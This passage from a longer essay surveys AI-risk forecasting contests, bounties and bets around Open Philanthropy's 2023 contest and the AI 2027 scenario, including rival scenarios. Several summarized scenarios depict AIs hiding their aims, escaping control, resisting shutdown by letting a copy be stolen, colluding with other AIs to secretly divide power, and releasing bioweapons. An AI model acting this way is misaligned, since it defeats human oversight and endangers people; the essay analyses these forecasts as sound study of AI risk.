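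The judges were employees who remained anonymous so that entrants could not tailor their essays to one person's opinions. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. The judges worked in one organisation and had easy access to each other's arguments, yet they disagreed by as much as the Future Fund had hoped an outsider could shift Beckstead's view. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

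Some readers wanted outside judges, arguing that a like-minded group would mostly reward its own views. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the worry about groupthink but said that an outsider could not easily judge what would change Open Philanthropy's thinking. Others agreed with him because the contest was meant to improve that organisation's decisions. Internal judges are the right people to report whether their minds have changed but, as Schukraft admitted, they may miss a good argument in an unfamiliar style.

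### Six essays, all on the sceptical side

The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these winners:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued that interest rates show financial markets do not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up.
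- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI fakes good aims during training, at under 1% by default.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) used classes of comparable events to get starting estimates for an AGI catastrophe or takeover.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that training AI to imitate people probably does not threaten human survival.
- Alex Bates ($25,000) argued that AI risk looks different once forecasters allow for uncertainty about each number they put in.

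Only the first is about timing. Another essay on timing, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), also used interest rates as evidence. It won nothing, but under the Future Fund's rules it would have earned $1.5 million if it had convinced Beckstead.

### If markets expected AGI

*AGI and the EMH*, an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.

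The argument is that expecting either safe or unsafe AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Someone who expects safe AI to make them extremely rich in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects unsafe AI to kill them by then has even less. If enough people expect either outcome, they save less, so there is less money to lend and borrowers must offer higher rates.

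Economists write the relationship as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. σ measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

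At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and it had been below zero that March. Nobody is certain about AI, of course, so the essay also builds a model with a yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies (the Future Fund's figure) and otherwise growth jumps to 30%. The model gives these increases in the 30-year real rate:

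| Belief about transformative AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 |

Real rates in the essay's data never went above 5%, so the last two rows look impossible unless the market had missed something. Chow and his colleagues said readers could either accept that AI was further off than many researchers thought, or believe that markets were wrong and bet on rising rates. They estimated the potential profit in American government bonds alone at about $1 trillion.

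The evidence against moderate forecasts is much weaker. With no AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the actual figure. The rates it predicts for the Future Fund's 20% estimate and 10% threshold differ by only 0.6 points, so a model with a 1.2-point error can't tell them apart. Real rates had also risen by two points during 2022, which the essay attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. The essay also doesn't help with the contest's second question, because raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% only moves the predicted rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

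### What has happened to the argument since

One objection is that clever investors have no reason to make the bet. A trader who expects to be dead or very rich after AGI has no use for profits that arrive then, so the bet only pays if everyone else notices early enough for the trader to spend the money. On this view, rates would rise only when tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their plans, and would be weak evidence of what experts think. The essay had partly anticipated this, conceding that the bet fails if AI kills everybody before the market reacts, but noting that anyone who expects this should still borrow and spend more now, whatever the market does later.

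The economist Caleb Maresca has also challenged the assumption that AI makes savers richer. In his model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In it, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain little or lose out. Chow and his colleagues had considered inequality but thought that the rich would dominate the market and that growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone.

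*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how American government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If the essay is right, an impressive model should push long-term yields up. Instead, average yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated in 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

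In the simplest economic model, this means that each release made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of either extinction or limitless plenty, which would be a strange response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi think the implied changes are surprisingly large and discuss several explanations, including Maresca's, without choosing one. Their results suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously, and make it hard to read low rates as proof that investors don't expect it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise after releases of models that anyone can download, which further complicates the interpretation.

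Meanwhile, the overall level of interest rates has risen a lot. The American 30-year real yield was around 3% by August 2026, according to Robertson (2026), *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. It has risen about 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022, slightly more than the essay's model adds for a 20% chance of AI by 2043. Anyone who followed the essay's advice and bet on higher rates has probably done well. But Robertson's sources mostly attribute the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and by technology companies building data centres. Borrowing to build AI raises rates even if no saver expects AI to make them rich or kill them.

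Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent increase in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, but think inflation and government deficits matter more, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Yields have therefore moved in the direction that believers in early AGI would have predicted, but for a mixture of reasons that nobody can separate cleanly. The low rates the essay cited now look like poor evidence that AGI was far away.

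### Whether the funder changed its mind

Open Philanthropy's judges said they did not endorse every argument in the six winning essays. They sometimes rewarded an essay that argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, because it gave others something definite to answer. They could easily imagine a different panel picking different winners, and they did not want researchers to treat the winning essays as a guide to what the organisation would fund.

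The announcement gave no probabilities from before and after the contest, which is odd because changed beliefs had counted for two-thirds of the marks. When a forum reader asked how far the organisation's views had moved, Schukraft said that it had no single view, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than his colleagues, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to their position.

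The market essay came closest to exposing a new crux. It identified an assumption that clearly matters, that bond prices would reflect the approach of AGI, and its first prize suggests that people on the other side took it seriously. But without an account of what it changed in their thinking, there is no way to tell whether they had overlooked the point or had already considered it and just liked how the essay put it.

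Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for work that had not been entered in the contest, the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament had asked forecasters and specialists to estimate the chances of various catastrophes and try to persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022, before the contest opened. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament specifically, but in December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later work, some of which studied cruxes directly, so it was praising a group it already supported. Even so, it is a little awkward for the essay contest that the challenge Open Philanthropy rated best came from a project that started without it.

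### One premise at a time

All six prizewinners could choose which questions to address. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 secretly works against its makers. Wheaton could argue that this kind of deception is very unlikely and stop there. A rival scenario based on the same argument would also have to show what OpenBrain does with an obedient superintelligence, how China responds, and who ends up in charge. Chow and his colleagues could leave open whether AI was far off or investors were failing to anticipate it, but a scenario writer would have to choose one and give interest rates consistent with it.

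An essay is easier to judge than a scenario. A reader who disagrees with an essay can usually point to the premise at fault, whereas a reader who finds a scenario unbelievable may be objecting to any of a dozen choices. But an essayist can ignore what the argument implies for everything else, which a scenario writer has to work out.

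## The 2025 bounty for alternatives to AI 2027

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it offered money for arguments against single forecasts and for whole rival stories. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team made four offers:

- $100 to anyone who found an error in its work
- at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, so much that it would have written the scenario substantially differently
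- a bet with anyone who disagreed about a forecast
- $2,500 to anyone who wrote a high-quality alternative scenario

The page gives no deadline and names no judge for the scenario bounty, and it explains "high-quality" only by listing three earlier works that would have qualified. The page also includes no equivalent of the outside panel that the Future Fund planned for entrants who suspected the fund was being stubborn.

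The offer was still on the page in March 2026. But in December 2025 the team had written in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a long reply to a pseudonymous blogger, that it "ran a contest" to encourage other scenarios. The past tense suggests that the team considered the contest finished.

The bounties were small. The Future Fund had promised at least $500,000 for a large enough change in one of its main probabilities, 2,000 times the minimum here. Someone who spent 100 hours on a rival scenario would earn $25 an hour, and only if the team liked it. The team had worked on *AI 2027* for more than half a year.

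### Three scenarios that already met the standard

The first example, "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years", is the closest to *AI 2027*. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published it in February 2025. In the story, a company's AI takes over AI research, hides its real aims and escapes its makers' control. It then stirs up a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons that kill most people. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs wait until humans have handed them power and a large robot economy before killing anyone. Clymer assumes an AI would attack earlier, while it still depended on people for much of its physical work.

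"A History of The Future", also from February 2025, is by a writer using the name L Rudolf L and runs to 2040. AI becomes extremely good at mathematics and programming, but these skills carry over only slowly to work where success is harder to check. Companies mostly manage to build AIs that do what they are told. People who work for a living gradually lose their economic importance, and with it much of their influence over governments. The story differs from *AI 2027* on two big assumptions: progress is more gradual, and the AIs don't rebel.

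"AI and Leviathan", written by the economist Samuel Hammond in 2023, is mostly a three-part argument, with some dated speculation about what might follow. Hammond assumes that powerful AI will spread through society faster than governments can adapt. People and companies would use it to get around slow public institutions, and states might either lose control or use AI to watch everybody. No small group decides the future in Hammond's scenario, whereas in *AI 2027* a few people do, because the AI that matters stays inside one or two companies' data centres.

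These examples set a standard of quality but did not require much disagreement with *AI 2027*. Clymer's scenario also has rapid automation of research, a treacherous AI and a human catastrophe, so a writer could have earned $2,500 for a good story without challenging any major assumption. Hammond had already been involved with *AI 2027*, which lists him among the people who reviewed the text before publication.

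### Whether the money produced new work

All three works existed before the offer, as did an alternate branch by David Abecassis, who had contributed early ideas to *AI 2027*. The team linked to his branch from its site.

*A medium scenario* by Chapin Lenthall-Cleary, Cole Gaboriault and Alicia Lopez (2025) is the best evidence that the offer produced something new. They published it on 1 June, about two months after *AI 2027*, and said they wrote it for the project's call for alternate timelines. The team also counts *Slopworld 2035* (2025), by the blogger titotal, as a response to its contest, but this is weaker evidence because titotal presented it as illustrating fears about overused, mediocre AI and did not mention a bounty. *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* cites the project's hope of starting a broad conversation, which is a reason to write even without a prize.

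Research on prizes in general is a little more encouraging. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held for new farm technology. Prizes attracted many more competitors and improved the quality of patents at the time, and medals had a larger effect than money. These gains did not come just from inventors switching from other projects.

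If writers respond to prizes as Victorian makers of farm machinery did, the team's attention was probably worth more to them than $2,500. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and a link from the team could bring an unknown writer a large audience. But a scenario bounty rewards effort less predictably than a prize for ploughs. A field trial shows fairly quickly whether a plough works, but nobody can test a scenario for 2035 this year, so the organisers have to rely on their own taste.

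Open Philanthropy had dealt with old work more directly by excluding essays first published before a set date, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Even this rule did not guarantee that the prize prompted the work, since essays published up to about six months before the contest opened could enter. The effect of the *AI 2027* bounty is also hard to isolate because the scenario had become famous. Many people would have responded without a prize, so a reply that arrived after April 2025 may have been prompted more by the scenario than by the bounty.

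### Two bets

By the time the team published its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* that spring, many people had offered bets and the team had confirmed two.

Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The team defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge the result.

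The bet is at even odds, so it favours whichever side is more likely to win. One of the team's models originally put the median date for a superhuman coder in August 2027, which made the team the favourite. After corrections, the same model's median was November 2029, which made Basch the favourite. In 2026 Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, the automated coder, moved earlier, to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project defines that milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using its AI. Kokotajlo's new date is a few months before the bet's deadline, so by that estimate the team is the favourite again.

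Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* will turn out less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021. If, as of April 2028, the new scenario is at least as accurate as the old one, Kulveit pays the *AI 2027* team $800. Otherwise the team pays him $100.

If p is the chance that the team wins, its average gain in dollars is 800p − 100(1 − p), or 900p − 100. This is zero when p is 1/9, about 11%. A team that gave itself a 25% chance would expect to make $125, and one that gave itself a 5% chance would expect to lose $55. Kulveit is risking $800 to win $100, so he has to be at least about 89% sure he is right to expect to break even.

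The round-up disagreed with Kokotajlo about these odds, calling them "criminal" and complaining that the team was basically giving Kulveit money. The complaint was partly a joke, but it implies that someone involved with *AI 2027* gave the scenario less than an 11% chance of matching its predecessor.

The predecessor sets a high standard. Astral Codex Ten observed that a reader who missed its publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after it appeared. *AI 2027* could get a lot right and still lose, so a win for Kulveit would be limited evidence about AI. The comparison is also difficult because the older scenario mostly covers chatbots and propaganda, while the newer one covers an intelligence explosion.

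The judges will be some combination of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AIs available at the time. The AI judges may have reasons to lie if the scenario in *AI 2027* has come true by then.

### Everyone wanted the same bet

The team was still looking for bets but had noticed that most offers came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. It could only bet on that "so many times before it gets boring". It preferred questions that depended less on that one, and especially wanted conditional bets about what would happen if there was an explosion in those years. In such bets, both sides usually keep their money if the condition is not met.

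Most would-be bettors therefore disputed only the first half of *AI 2027*, though its authors were much less sure of the second. They had designed a four-hour game in which 8 to 14 people act out the arrival of AGI, and had run it more than 30 times. The game starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. They chose that date because it was the last point at which the story felt anywhere close to a robust prediction.

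After that, every game went differently. Some AIs followed human intentions and others didn't, governments sometimes paid no attention, and a few games escalated to a third world war. Bets on whether the explosion happens can't test any of this, because they leave out the AI's treachery, the leaked memo and the committee's decision, which determine how the scenario ends.

Understandably, few people offered the conditional bets. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance expects 19 out of 20 such bets to be called off, and has probably spent little time thinking about what would follow one. The winnings might also be worthless after an explosion, as with bets on AGI through interest rates.

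A bet on the date also doesn't show why people disagree. In one online discussion of the scenario, a sceptic offered to bet $100 that AI agents would not have replaced human AI engineers by 2027. Someone defending the scenario asked for other disagreements that events would settle sooner. They agreed that a good test was whether AIs would keep managing longer and longer coding tasks. The sceptic expected this progress to falter, and the defender said that if it did, they would push back their own forecast. Another sceptic said this was not a crux, because they expected AIs to pass tests that take a human eight hours and still be unable to do an engineer's day of work. Both sceptics could have taken Basch's side of the bet, but continued progress on longer coding tasks would have changed only the first sceptic's mind.

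Steve Newman, a critic the team responded to in its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, gave more detailed reasons. The team had estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about 100 years if humans did all the research, and expected AI to cut this to about a year. Newman cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If 1% of those 100 years of work can't be sped up, that part alone takes a year. Newman thought there would be at least one such bottleneck.

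The team endorsed an answer by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. An AI better than the best humans at every part of AI research would leave no difficult tasks for slower humans to do, so the only serious bottleneck would be computing power for experiments. Greenblatt guessed that the best employees get about ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median employee. An AI as far above the best employees as they are above the median would gain another factor of ten, and one twice as far above them would gain a factor of 100. He admitted this looks aggressive, since it extends a pattern far beyond anything seen in people.

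This exchange raised the narrower question of whether better research judgement can make up for limited computing power. Evidence on that could arrive well before 2028, and both sides would learn more from it than from Basch's $100.

### What the team paid for

The offers for errors and changed minds did lead to payments of $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit and LessWrong, for their criticism of the team's model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Fixing all the problems they pointed out, and a few smaller ones the team found itself, moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. These figures use Lifland's settings for the simpler of the team's two models.

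One problem titotal found was a bug in how the model estimated how much AI speeds up AI research. At the start of the forecast, AI made research 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code multiplied these numbers and took the square root, which gives a speedup of about 3.06 times. Lifland had meant to do this only with the gains above normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives about 1.87 times. Extended back in time, the faulty calculation also implied that earlier AIs had slowed research down. Fixing this bug alone made the median forecast about nine months later.

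Johnson mainly criticized an assumption about how the model projects an AI's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The team gave a 45% chance to a version in which each doubling of this length is 10% easier than the last. In a simplified example, the first doubling takes 5 months, the next 4.5 and the one after that 4.05. An endless series of these doublings would take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so in just over four years the AI would be able to handle tasks of any length.

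That sum does not include the AI's starting ability. Johnson complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years. The team replied that the curve should not be applied to a sloth, and later explained that a weaker starting point should mean slower doublings. If the AI starts ten doublings further back, its first doubling should take about 14 months, and the whole series about 12 years.

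That answers the objection about the sloth, but the result still depends heavily on the 10%, which nobody can measure well. If each doubling is 8% easier than the last, the middle estimate for the team's later model, the total rises from 50 months to 62.5. If the doublings don't get easier at all, the AI never gets to the end of the series.

The team agreed that it should have made clearer how much this assumption influenced its conclusions. That comes close to identifying a new crux, because changing the assumption can move the forecast by years, and its importance was not obvious even though it was already in the published model. But the team did not move towards its critics on the assumption. By December 2025 it thought it should have given accelerating growth more than a 45% chance, even though its new model's dates were later overall.

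It is not clear that either payment was for changing the team's mind. The team described titotal's $500 as a reward for pointing out "some bugs and mistakes", and it still disagreed with most of the critique. Lifland first replied, in June 2025, that the criticisms were not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later edited the reply to say that they plausibly would be strong enough.

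There seems to be no public record of anyone receiving $2,500 for a scenario. In December 2025 the team praised *Slopworld 2035* and encouraged people to read it, but the $500 it reported paying titotal was for the critique of the model. None of the 2025 post titles in the AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* announces a winner or contest results. The known payments total $1,000, all for finding faults in a forecasting model, though a private payment for a scenario is possible.

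## Scenarios written in reply to AI 2027

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) was the first full story written in reply to *AI 2027*, and appeared on the forum LessWrong on 6 April 2025, within days of the original. It accepted most of the original's technical assumptions but changed the politics around them. Yitz wrote it for people who worried that the events of *AI 2027* were inevitable, and did not present it as the most likely future. He did not mention the $2,500 bounty, but Kokotajlo told him that very few people had taken up the offer and that his entry was the frontrunner for quality, though it did not yet meet the team's standard.

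### Three shocks and a delay

In Yitz's story, a trade war in 2025 grows into what people call a second Great Depression. OpenBrain's share price collapses, most other AI companies fail or nearly fail, and computing power becomes very expensive. Late in 2026, China invades Taiwan. Engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it. The United States and China start building replacements, which will take more than four years. The American president, facing a public that increasingly dislikes AI, limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself.

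The Chinese company DeepCent still builds a system in early 2027 that is somewhat better than its best human researcher. But this only triples the speed of research, and progress slows without new chips. By December the world is heading for an AI winter, a period of very slow progress. Campaigners hope that two world leaders will agree to hold back new chip factories until somebody solves alignment.

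The *AI 2027* team answered in its round-up that this could happen, and that such shocks were part of the reason its median date was later than its modal one. As an illustration, it gave a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest a 30% chance each. Like the monthly surprises in Lifland's example, each shock is too unlikely on its own to be included in the story. But if the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance of all three, as in Yitz's story, is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

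| Number of shocks | If they are independent | If a crash makes the others likelier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 48% |
| One | 44% | 25% |
| Two | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 3% | 11% |

The shocks in Yitz's story are clearly not independent, so the last column gives an invented example in which a crash raises the chances of war and of unrest to 60% each, while the overall chance of each shock stays at 30%. All three then happen together four times as often, and the chance of at least one falls from 66% to 52%. Yitz's world is therefore less far-fetched than 2.7% suggests, but the team's argument for a later median is also a little weaker than it looks.

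The length of the delay matters as much as its probability. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, worried that American tariffs could add 15–17% to the cost of a leading data centre. The team accepted the figure but noted that the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, 17% is about six weeks of growth. The team thought tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most, and that a full recession might matter more. The delay from losing Taiwan's factories, which the team did not estimate, would surely be much longer.

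Kokotajlo's main complaint was that Yitz's scenario stopped too soon. He found it plausible that a wrecked chip supply would prevent AGI in 2027, but wanted to know when AGI did arrive, what happened in 2028 and 2029, and how things ended for humanity. Another LessWrong user, StanislavKrym, had sketched an answer in which the shocks delay the danger by a few years without reducing it, and American and Chinese companies both reach badly aligned AI by 2030 with no chance to slow down and reconsider.

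The shocks don't count as a new crux because the team had already allowed for them. A smaller detail in the story is more promising. DeepCent expects thousands of copies of its AI to be worth thousands of extra researchers, but the copies think so much alike that they are worth about ten very fast colleagues. If real AIs turn out like this, an intelligence explosion would be much slower whatever happened to Taiwan. A commenter called mishka doubted that they would, but agreed that the question "seems to be an important crux". Mishka is not one of the original authors, though, and Kokotajlo did not address the question in his comments under the story, so it is unclear whether the team had overlooked the problem or already allowed for it.

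### One leading company or several

Max Harms replied the same week with *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), in which he went through the scenario section by section and described what he expected instead. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the essay gives his own views, not the institute's. His best guess, as in the scenario, was that everyone would be effectively dead within about six years. He thought humanity was most likely to lose control in 2028 rather than late 2027, but that the difference hardly mattered. He considered the "race" ending realistic and thought the "slowdown" ending needed several miracles.

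He disagreed about a good deal along the way:

- Several American companies would race each other, with no single OpenBrain far in front.
- China would not clearly fall behind, or need to "wake up" to the race.
- The Trump administration's AI policy would be less sane and predictable than in the story.
- Companies would sell their very advanced models instead of keeping them for internal use.
- The public would not take AI seriously even after seeing such models, and would dislike the companies less than the story predicts.
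- Humanoid robots would matter less, since the world already has billions of humans.

The team said many of these points were good and answered a few. It expected the administration's policies to vary wildly in quality, but saw recently tightened limits on chip exports to China as a sign that officials sometimes listened to sensible people. It noted that OpenAI's net approval rating was already −24 and expected job losses to lower it further.

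On the number of companies, it replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that a short lead would grow into a large gap during an intelligence explosion. If AI makes research 50 times as fast, a company that reaches that speed one month before its rivals does about four years' worth of ordinary research in that month.

One member of the team wrote in a comment under the LessWrong version of *Thoughts on AI 2027* that, over the previous six months, they had come to think the race was closer than the scenario implied. They still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, because the race was unusually close and would probably spread out again.

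Harms had therefore found an assumption that at least one of the authors was willing to give up. But he thought humanity would lose control whether one company led or several did, so his essay gives no reason to think the number of leading companies determines the outcome.

### An AI that resists shutdown

Steven Veld took up that question in January 2026 and combined it with an older objection from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk. Dai had asked why Agent-4 does nothing effective to save itself in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, when people catch it working against them. Agent-4 helps to run OpenBrain's network security, so it could presumably read the discussions about its treachery and act before anyone cut off its shared memory.

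Kokotajlo said he had considered this objection and decided to leave the story as it was. He said that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but mediocre at corporate politics, that the committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight, and that an early escape attempt would be very risky. He conceded that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the "slowdown" ending.

Veld wrote his scenario while on MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing its events. Both his scenario and David Abecassis's alternate branch came from the *AI 2027* team's own network rather than in reply to the open call. The AI Futures Project links to Abecassis's branch but doesn't discuss where it disagrees with *AI 2027*, so there is no discussion to apply the crux test to.

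AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back. Veld kept the original dates because changing too many things would make it hard to tell which change mattered. He did make some smaller changes, making alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and the AIs' ability to persuade people more important.

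Competition pushes the companies to release powerful systems early. A NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, which turns the public against AI and brings much closer government supervision. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its treachery, so it quietly lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, which is also working against its makers, agrees to join forces with the copy. The American government has Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, examine each other. Elara-3 appears more trustworthy, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

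By then, Agent-4 has copies elsewhere. It offers itself to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The two hostile AIs, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, gain influence over a lot of military hardware but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. The world signs a public treaty that halts AI development and later allows it under a speed limit, while the AIs secretly divide up the rest of the universe. DeepCent's AI gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Humans survive and settle other planets, but lose three-quarters of what they might have had.

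In Veld's account, close competition between several companies has both good and bad effects. A tighter race leaves less time for safety, but the public gets some warning from earlier releases, and more companies means more kinds of AI. If each company has an independent 20% chance of building an AI that does what people want, the chance that at least one such AI exists rises from 20% with one company to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, with three. But with three companies, the chance that at least one builds a bad AI is over 99%. The outcome then depends on whether good AIs can contain bad ones, and Veld saw arguments on both sides.

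His fairly happy ending depends on some favourable choices. He considered both the deal and a world war plausible, and chose the deal largely because it was easier to work out. A reader named another favourable choice, arguing that people would forget four hospital deaths within days and that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident before attitudes changed. Kokotajlo had raised much the same worry about convenient small accidents in FLI's contest.

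Veld was surprised to end up so close to the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* after changing so much in the middle. He had tried two other endings and found problems with both. He could not tell whether the similarity reflected something real about such situations or his own lack of imagination, since he had borrowed the treaty-enforcing AI from the original. Anchoring would produce the same result, and a writer who works closely with the original authors seems especially prone to it.

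Kokotajlo thought the plot moved a bit too fast and was a bit too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things often happened in the team's games. He also admitted it was a flaw in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". This clearly differs from his answer to Wei Dai, but Agent-4's resistance was not a new crux, because Wei Dai had already raised it and Kokotajlo had considered it even before that.

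The alliance between the two hostile AIs is a better candidate. Kokotajlo wrote that he had not carefully considered what would happen if a stolen Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart thought about cooperating. The outcome depends on whether they do, since Veld thought each would probably end up powerless without the other. This meets the first two parts of the test, and Kokotajlo's praise for the analysis nearly meets the third. But Kokotajlo had helped to shape the story, so he was hardly on the other side. Veld raised a question that was new to the team, but it didn't expose a disagreement with anyone.

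### AI copies outside the labs

Alvin Ånestrand had used the idea of an escaped Agent-4 in a scenario he wrote independently in 2025. He was one of several hundred people who reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, but his project had no connection to the bounty. He joked that he couldn't afford prizes and could offer critics only his "sincere appreciation".

*AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* diverges from AI 2027 in mid-2026, when a company openly releases an AI that can keep copies of itself running without human control. Some people let it loose carelessly and others deliberately. In Ånestrand's scenario, about 100,000 copies are running by November 2026. Of these, 70% are trying to make money, 20% are working on mostly government-initiated cyber operations, 7% have various other aims and 3% are trying to do harm. By early 2027 there are about a million copies.

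None of these early AIs is clever enough to take over, but they cause constant trouble, which makes governments cooperate earlier than in *AI 2027* and helps a large protest movement grow. Other companies also get hold of OpenBrain's Agent-2, which shrinks OpenBrain's lead to two months and gives it less reason to keep the model secret. When Agent-4 escapes in October 2027, the world already has some experience of dealing with rogue AI. The story ends with two politically balanced "half-worlds" that expand into the solar system together, under superintelligent supervision and a treaty.

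Ånestrand could reuse most of the events in *AI 2027* for the months before Agent-4's escape. To work out what would happen afterward, he compared four older stories about escaped AIs in a preparatory post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, including the bounty examples by Clymer and Hammond. In the two stories where the AI escapes unnoticed, including Clymer's, humans lose quickly. In Hammond's story, weak AIs escape early, everybody knows about it, and they become one problem among many. Ånestrand's timeline starts like Hammond's, but later a far more capable AI escapes too.

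It assumes that weak AIs outside anyone's control can change world politics before a superhuman AI exists. This assumption changes the outcome from American dominance to a balance between two powers. The *AI 2027* team does not seem to have published a detailed answer, so it is unconfirmed whether this is the crux of the disagreement. The team helped with Veld's scenario, but that scenario doesn't settle the matter because its copies start to spread only after Agent-4 is superhuman.

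### Replies from outside AI safety

Nearly all of these writers belonged to the small community that already discussed AI risk online. The best-known outsider to respond was Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) is an argument rather than a story. He observed that most critics attacked the scenario's speed. The length of the tasks that AIs could do on their own had recently been doubling about every seven months, and he calculated that at this rate it would reach the length of a whole human career in the mid-2030s. A career of 80,000 hours is about 16 doublings from a one-hour task, which would take a little over nine years.

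Kokotajlo agreed that slower progress would allow people to build more defensive technology, and challenged Buterin to write his own version of events. A blogger using the name Shanzson took up the challenge instead. Shanzson described the resulting scenario, *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, as "Vitalik-inspired" and agreed with Buterin that *AI 2027* might underestimate humans. The public challenge produced this new scenario without any money. The dispute about defence seems to narrowly fail the crux test, because the point Kokotajlo conceded depends on the speed of AI progress, which the two sides already knew they disagreed about.

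Titotal's *Slopworld 2035* is further from the original. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* requires an AI that can outwit everybody, but titotal's story drops that assumption and still ends in a bad future. The team praised the story, but that doesn't mean they agree that overuse of mediocre AI could matter more than AI's ability. *A medium scenario* is the only one of these replies whose authors said they wrote it for the call.

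### Ten endings without a call

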